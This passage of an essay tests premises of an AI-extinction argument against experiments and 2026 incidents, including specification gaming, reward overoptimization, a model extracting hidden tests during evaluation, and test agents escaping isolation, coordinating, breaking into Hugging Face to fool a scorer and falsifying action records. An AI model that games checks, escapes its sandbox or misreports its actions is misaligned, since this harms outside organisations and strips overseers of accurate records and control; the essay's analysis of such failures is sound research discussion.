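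When the December 2024 survey asked about particular scenarios over the next 30 years, 46 percent of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals, and 83 percent were that concerned about AI making false information easier to spread. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. A researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and, without contradiction, worry more about something else, particularly a harm that has already started.

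## Experiments on systems that find unintended solutions

By the 1990s, simple computer programs were finding solutions their designers had not foreseen. Experiments on such programs and their successors bear directly on premises 3 and 4, that nobody can foresee an AI's methods or list the harmful ones in advance. Researchers have also measured how hard a system can optimise a flawed goal before the results get worse, and whether more capable systems do more damage.

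### Empty lists and flipped bricks

In digital evolution, a computer copies candidate programs with random changes, scores each one by a formula, and breeds the next generation from the highest scorers. The process has no understanding of the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes in which the results surprised the people running the process.

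Several experiments concern GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a set of text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

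Charles Ofria's experiment resembles the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until its designers can no longer correct it. Ofria wanted to stop self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. When Ofria made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so a mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. He succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors. The organisms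 could not have intended to deceive him; they evolved to evade the test because the mutants that passed it survived.

Machine-learning researchers have found similar behaviour in agents that learn from rewards. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they had collected about 60 examples. A robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face, so it turned the red brick upside down. A boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and learned to circle the same few blocks instead of finishing the race. A simulated hand, trained by people who judged whether it had grasped an object, learned to fool them by hovering between the object and the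 camera.

Arbital's tic-tac-toe program, which escapes the board by misusing its computer, has a mild counterpart in a 1997 tournament at the University of Texas at Austin. Students entered programs that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to extend their record of the board to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed.

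These cases are good evidence that designers miss things, even in tiny worlds and against a search far less clever than they are. They don't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues picked their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and people don't submit stories about programs that behaved as expected. Most of the cases ended well. For example, researchers eventually got properly repaired software from GenProg by changing the scoring or ruling out certain behaviour. In a project that ended worse, physicists wanted a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, and evolution put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model to prevent this, but evolution found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

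Krakovna and colleagues expect better optimisers to make the problem worse, because a very good algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. But they also credit the same inventiveness with AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished human experts and was pivotal in a game of Go against Lee Sedol. Although nobody had foreseen that move, it was what the designers wanted.

### The rise and fall of the true score

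In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much optimisation is too much for language models trained with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Checking the results against people's real preferences at every stage would have been very expensive, so they used a stand-in for the people.

Their stand-in was a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

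They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the experimenter keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases, the distance *d* from the original model is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that appears in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. For best-of-*n*:

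d² = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

Here and below, log is the natural logarithm. As *d* increased, the true score R rose and then fell. These formulas fit the results well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. With best-of-*n*, the true score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and the benefit is gone by twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the benefit is gone by about 2.7 times that distance.

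The table shows a best-of-*n* curve with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25. A score of 0 is the average for the original model's answers, and 1 is one standard deviation better.

| Number of answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | −0.49 |

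Choosing from ten answers already gives most of the benefit. Beyond 150 answers, the proxy's rating of the chosen answer keeps rising while the answer gets worse.

Gao and colleagues arrived at the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 before testing it up to 60,000, so this was a real prediction. Applying the formula beyond 60,000 is extrapolation. They write that the β term implies an unbounded loss as optimisation continues, but in best-of-*n* sampling every candidate is an answer the original model could have produced, so the true score can't fall below that of the worst candidate.

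Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could withstand more optimisation, and the true score reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that the larger one did not do more damage. It wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between its proxy score and its true score was also nearly the same, which surprised the researchers. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether harm grows with capability. It is mildly reassuring, but it covers only two model sizes.

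They warn against extrapolating it. None of their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they think the pattern may not hold for models that can. They also mention a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and others, in which some agents' behaviour changed abruptly as they became more capable. A smooth curve fitted to weak systems would not predict such a change.

The gold model itself only approximates what people want, so the experiment can't detect failures like the hovering hand, where the people supplying the labels were fooled.

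Gao and colleagues also found that the usual penalty for departing from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early, although they suspect that this depends on the training settings. A more promising remedy is to collect new labels and retrain the proxy during training. If the constants stay the same, doing this *k* times should add β × d × log k to the final score. They did not test this prediction, which comes from the formula, but it agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that people can avoid the losses by updating an incomplete goal.

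Later work found the same curve in some newer training methods, which adjust the language model directly from people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score, and the formula fitted surprisingly well. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't stop the true score from falling and may have made the problem worse.

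Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. Both their theory and their measurements suggest that:

best achievable gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

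M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on d². Optimisation beyond about log M brings no benefit and may do harm. Marklund and colleagues had proved that a mild push towards a crude goal can help, but had not established how mild it has to be. The log M threshold answers that question for one simple setting.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a proxy with more data. Doubling the achievable gain requires quadrupling log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so a thousand comparisons would have to become a trillion. However, Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which averaging over multiple reward models, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, reduced over-optimisation.

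### Cheating by a frontier model

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, is far more capable than any of the models in Gao's experiments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, tried to measure its 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

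METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software for running agents. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

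| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. It thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

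One model's high rate can't establish a trend, and GPT-5.6 Sol probably wasn't the most capable model of its time. METR judged from other evidence that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. A model's training may affect this rate as much as its capability does.

METR's definition of cheating covers two different problems. One is exploiting a bug that nobody knew about, which is the problem in premise 4, since nobody could have put the bug on a list. The other is using a strategy that the instructions disallow. A complete list would not prevent this, because the strategy was already forbidden. The designers also need the prohibition to affect what the model does, and a sentence in the instructions doesn't guarantee that if training has rewarded high scores however the model got them.

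METR was reassured, on balance, that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. There was some reason for that concern, since the model showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Ofria's organisms evolved to pass his tests even without such awareness.

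### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A system that cheats again and again for a higher score is at least failing in a consistent direction. The extinction argument needs something similar, an AI that pursues the wrong goal steadily over a long period. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail like this or simply make erratic mistakes. They ran each model many times on the same question, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

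error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. The measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose an AI should set a thermostat to 20 degrees. If it always chooses 24, its average squared error is 16, all from bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it chooses 16 half the time and 24 the other half, its average squared error is again 16, but all from variance, and its incoherence is 100 percent. An AI with a misaligned goal would be more like the one that always chooses 24.

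Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a family of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about safety. On all the tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which could have explained the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but clearly more incoherent.

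The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the right target than at reaching it reliably.

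They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If that is right, it counts against the later premises, because many copies of an AI that each fail in a different way would have trouble taking over, and industrial accidents rarely cause deaths worldwide.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that Anthropic's paper switches between it and the ordinary meaning of the word. The complaint about the meaning is largely fair. The measure ignores the size of the error, so even a thermostat that wavers between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees scores 100 percent. An AI that carried out its plans correctly 999 times in 1,000, and whose rare failures were all different, would have very incoherent errors and still be extremely effective,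 so incoherence in this sense doesn't mean that an AI is too muddled to be dangerous.

The study also leaves out most of premise 1. Its tasks had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched them reasonably well. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They expect the second part to dominate when the objective is bad, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not that one. The study is therefore some evidence that a well-chosen objective won't produce a coherent wrong goal by accident. For a badly chosen objective, Hägele and colleagues share the pessimists' concern and call for more research on reward hacking.

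Incoherent errors are also easier to correct. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, to about a thirty-second with 32 answers, while bias didn't change. But averaging requires a model to answer the same question repeatedly, and many actions happen once and can't be undone.

### Fixes and new tasks

If training can also reduce consistent failures, premise 4 matters less, because people don't need to list every harmful act if they can make a system less inclined to commit any of them. The largest recent test of this is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known problems, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents proposed training methods, tried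 them on a small language model and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours.

The agents were themselves optimising a proxy, a score on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75 percent of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, kept the test questions hidden, and had a separate AI check every method's code for shortcuts.

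The fixes mostly worked on new tests. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used an auditing tool called Petri to run open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better on almost every problem. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

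One of their checks is especially relevant to Goodhart's law. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, but it did when they had to satisfy several different benchmarks at once. One would expect this if each benchmark has its own loopholes and the easiest way to do well on all of them is to behave better.

The agents also did better than human experts, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20 percent. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An earlier project, *A3* (Zhang,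 Sleight and Benton, 2026), also used an AI agent to reduce several failures, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

These are real successes against problems that people had already identified and knew how to measure. Most of the target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten problems together, but the agents in those searches were optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The study did not test whether the fixes prevent failures of a kind nobody has described yet.

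Anthropic's experience with its own commercial models is less encouraging on that point. While investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, the company found that a fault it calls biased reasoning had become less common from one model to the next, probably because of better training environments. But its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Like Ofria, the company responded to an unexpected failure by improving its tests. It added some for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

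### What the experiments can settle

The modest version of premise 3 is about as well established as anything in this debate, because people have failed for decades to foresee the methods of optimisers much less intelligent than themselves. The stronger version, that people could never foresee or even recognise a superintelligence's methods, has much less support. Researchers understood these tricks once they looked closely, and many are of familiar kinds, such as attacking the scoring code or exploiting a bug in a simulator. But this would be true of any list of known tricks, because the list could not include a trick that nobody could recognise.

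On premise 4, the experiments show that the first list of prohibitions is usually incomplete, and that people can often improve it by watching the system fail, changing something and running it again. This works because a failure sets them back only an afternoon. A proponent of the extinction argument can accept these successes and reply that nobody gets a second attempt after extinction. That reply is strongest if the first serious failure causes extinction. If smaller failures of the same kind come first, people can learn from them, and the results on unseen benchmarks suggest that the lessons may also apply to cases they have not seen.

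None of the experiments can settle premise 5, that the AI's method is lethal, because none of them offered a lethal option to a system able to use it. GenProg, for example, could at worst delete some files. A direct test would require giving a misaligned superintelligence the means to kill everyone. A safer experiment would give an AI a simulated factory with simulated people in the way and see whether it spared them. The result would be useful, but it would apply to a superintelligence only if the AI treated the simulation as real and kept the same priorities after becoming vastly more powerful.

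Even so, many of these systems needed little to succeed. The empty list, the sleeping program and the upside-down brick all took less effort than the intended solutions and no extra resources. A system that can get a perfect score this easily, like Gallow's milk-delivery AI, has little reason to seek power. This is only limited reassurance, because each of these systems worked on a small task in a closed environment and faced no threat from anyone.

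## What AI agents have done in use and in testing

In the experiments above, researchers usually lost an afternoon when a system found a loophole. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went looking for loopholes outside the test and broke into another company's servers. That attack and three smaller cases from the same year test the argument's premises in settings where an agent can affect real organisations. In each case, it matters whether anyone foresaw the method, whether anyone foresaw the kind of harm, and whether people could correct the problem afterwards.

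### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran these tests with weaker safeguards than its products have, to find out what the models could do. It meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the weakness.

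Agents that were stuck on such tasks got around the restrictions, reached the internet and began leaving messages for one another. METR sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part in the messaging. But of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined it.

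The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. The company's security team had to launch an emergency response, but 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the attack did no major damage to the company's systems or customers. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated too much for METR to measure its time horizon.

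METR's investigators found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI's scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers in Hugging Face's datasets, as Fortune (2026) and other early reports had said. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need an answer key. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. The scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 60 were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scorer, while around 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

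These figures are rough because the investigators delegated much of the reading of about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, adds that the reasoning a language model writes down doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its decision. The agents' motives are therefore less certain than their actions.

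Nobody gave these agents the goal of getting into other people's computers, but 66 of the 100 showed an interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. OpenAI reports that some stopped working on their own task and pursued whatever might help the group. This looks like instrumental convergence, and it arose from a modest goal. Unlike Gallow's milk-delivery AI, an agent with an impossible task can't succeed within the rules, so even a slim chance of succeeding outside them may be worth taking if failure brings no further penalty. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise a broken task and stop safely, which should remove some of that incentive.

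Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. A few declined to join, and one vetoed another agent's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

### Discovery and response

OpenAI had plenty of warning. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent leaving messages and agents reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal system. The people who handled the crash didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They closed the unauthorised access they had found and rebuilt the system, but by 8 July, when OpenAI says the rebuild was complete, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and one another. This resembles Arbital's story of the AI that switches from giving people heroin to giving them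 cocaine, since the agents found another route when one was blocked.

Most of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, and METR's investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. An alarm at OpenAI went off only on 19 July. According to 80,000 Hours, a separate group of agents triggered it by breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The next day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It then locked away the research model, delayed some training, tightened the isolation of its test systems and extended its monitoring.

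Nobody foresaw the method, which combined several previously unknown software flaws, but the kind of harm was much easier to foresee. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the attack a natural result of two well-known facts: AI systems had been cheating on tests for years, and they had recently become as good at hacking as the best humans. But the scale surprised people who study such behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected a few separate escapes and a search for answer keys.

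Ordinary safeguards might have prevented the attack even though nobody could have listed the methods beforehand. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's software and instructions, it found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This claim deserves some caution because OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors in its review. But neither safeguard requires knowing the method in advance. The attack therefore supports premise 3 and the first half of premise 4 (that people can't list the harmful methods), but not the stronger claim that every other safeguard will fail too.

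In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the hack more a systems problem than an alignment problem. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers it as much a failure of alignment as of security. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The hundredfold reduction came from a package that included both instructions to the model and technical controls, so it doesn't settle this.

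### Three smaller cases

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

Scientific American reports that in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope, spread across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious run, an agent using one of Anthropic's Mythos models tried to get the maintainer of a software project to accept its code. The institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Staff noticed unusual network traffic, the maintainer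 rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

| Case | Did anyone foresee the method? | Did anyone foresee the kind of harm? | Could people correct it? |
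|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Yes, though not its scale | Yes, but only after the agents had taken data |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Apparently not, since the tests were misconfigured | Yes, hacking was what the tests measured | Partly, since the break-ins had already happened |
| UK AI Security Institute | Apparently not in detail | Broadly, since the tests had defined limits | Yes, before the code was accepted |
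| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not publicly known | Yes, OpenAI tested for it | Yes, by withholding the model |

The table can include only failures that somebody noticed and disclosed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Alexander asks how many similar incidents have never come to light, which nobody can determine from the public record.

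### Whether AI systems have "alien drives"

Yudkowsky and Soares had argued before these incidents that bad behaviour reveals what really motivates AI systems. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online supplement, they accept that modern AIs are helpful to most users most of the time. But an AI with strange drives that merely coincide with helpfulness under ordinary conditions would be helpful too. They therefore look at unusual cases, and list six as signs of "alien" drives:

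- Claude Opus 4's blackmail, scheming, self-spreading programs and messages to itself
- several models' choice to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks
- antisemitic posts by Grok, xAI's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT's extreme flattery of users after an update
- chatbots that drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide

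In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that all of this is recognisably human, pointing out that Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare and that most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic. Barnett argued in 2023 that human values were proving easier to specify than Yudkowsky had expected. He and his co-authors founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

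Yudkowsky and Soares give a possible answer on another page of the supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* They compare a chatbot's human personalities to masks, and say that what matters is the machinery that chooses the mask. ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage such delusions. But people are inconsistent too, so this example doesn't show that the machinery is alien.

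The behaviour of the Hugging Face agents offers some evidence for both sides. They encouraged one another, deferred to apparent authority and excused their conduct because their peers were doing the same. One agent had misgivings about running unauthorised code until another posted a message telling it to go ahead. This is all very human, but some agents also deliberately ruined their own chance of passing the test so that the others could learn something about the scorer. If the same models behave far better with ChatGPT's instructions and software, that would fit the view that their apparent character is a mask that changes with circumstances.

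Whether AI motives are "alien" may not matter much to the extinction argument. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay observes that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be disastrous, and Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motives could be safe. The distinction matters most for premise 5. An AI with roughly human motives might seize power, but it would probably care at least a little whether people lived, and keeping them alive would take very few of its resources. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares fairly warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice, but the six cases don't show complete indifference either.

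### Whether training resembles evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction of strange drives largely on comparing training to evolution, which left humans craving ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this comparison fails because natural selection can act only on genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can store at most 750 megabytes, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Nothing a person learns during life is written into the genome. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, directly adjusts each of a network's internal numbers, so it has much finer control over the result.

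They think people do get what they train for, and suggest comparing training to a child's upbringing instead. A person raised in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably agree.

Their point about the genome weakens the analogy considerably. But fine control over a network's numbers doesn't guarantee control over its motives, since several different motives might produce the same score. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the important questions are which mechanisms produce the nice behaviour and what those mechanisms would pursue in a superintelligence. The comparison with upbringing is also flawed, because a child shares inborn dispositions with the adults who raise it. An AI starts without them, though it learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

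OpenAI's investigation offers some evidence on this question. During a training run that contributed to the research model, elaborate cheating became more common, and training rewarded the cheating. The model later cheated on ExploitGym. In this respect OpenAI got the behavior it had trained for, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but had done so unintentionally. Their claim is therefore compatible with premise 1 when developers reward behavior they don't want.

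The unauthorised messages had a different origin. OpenAI believes that models that had learned to work together on shared tasks started doing so where they weren't supposed to. That is closer to the failure Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which training for one kind of behaviour produces another. Even so, the result was a recognisable extension of what the models had learned rather than an unrelated desire.

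### Whether the theory can be tested

Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can't be proved wrong. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, no present evidence can count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly behavior is weak evidence that it really is friendly, because its developers trained it to seem that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker's homemade cookies might also be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

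How strongly a conversation supports one theory over another depends on how probable it is under each. Suppose one theory predicts that a chatbot will do something seriously harmful in one conversation in 1,000, and another predicts one in 100,000. A single harmful conversation favours the first theory by 100 to 1, while a single harmless one hardly distinguishes them. But 1,000 harmless conversations in a row favour the second theory by about 2.7 to 1, and 10,000 by about 20,000 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat a rare failure as strong evidence, provided they also count the huge number of harmless conversations.

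Good behaviour can't rule out a treacherous turn. But the six cases aren't evidence of one either, because an AI with a long-term plan to seem harmless would have good reason not to blackmail anyone now.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum defends purely logical arguments by arguing that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable. That is reasonable, and a theory that nobody can test yet may still be true. But the lack of tests limits how confident anyone should be, and an argument that current evidence can't check isn't enough to support a figure like 99.5 percent.

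Some pessimists made a testable prediction. Alexander points to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. *AI 2027* predicted that training AIs to complete long tasks would give them goals based on success at those tasks, and that they would pursue these goals in ways their developers didn't intend. The Hugging Face attack fits this prediction very well. But Barnett and colleagues also named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks, because existing systems already did it. The attack supports the general prediction that agents would be misaligned, but it doesn't test the prediction of extinction.

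### Whether there is only one chance

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI can become safe the way cars and planes did, through repeated correction. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI released models, observed problems and patched them, and the models became much more controllable. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can learn from weak systems, but they think the decisive test comes later, when an AI is strong enough to kill everyone and to resist any change to its goals. Solutions must then work "on the first try", because nobody would be left to correct a failure (see premise 6).

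Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line between the time before AIs could take over the world and the time after. They compare future AIs with Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world. If AIs spend a long time in that middle range, people can watch them fail and make adjustments. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about dragons. They argue that unfriendly dragons will roast their owners once fully grown, so it doesn't matter much whether they grow up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows whether growing up more slowly would make dragons safer, since dragons don't exist.

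Both sides could be partly right. There may be only one first encounter with an AI that nobody can stop, but how much people have learned by then matters a great deal. Suppose the first of ten generations of AI has a 30 percent chance of a serious failure, and corrections halve that chance with each new generation. By the tenth, the chance is about 0.06 percent. If the corrections instead teach AIs to hide their faults, observed failures might fall just as fast while the real chance stays at 30 percent. A gradual approach gives people more opportunities to learn, but only if they can tell these two cases apart.

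The July attack shows that a middle range exists, because the agents could defeat several layers of security but couldn't stop Hugging Face from shutting them out. When they lost access, some assumed there was a fault and decided to wait. OpenAI could then lock the model away, study what it had done and change how it trained the next one. Barnett and colleagues expected this kind of correction.

Yudkowsky and Soares could point out how slow the response was. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the alarm on 19 July, and the repairs made in early July held for only a few days. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents wanted to fool the scorer, with little sign of trying to deceive people. But people need accurate records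 to correct an AI, so successful tampering could leave them unable to do so before any AI was strong enough to resist openly.

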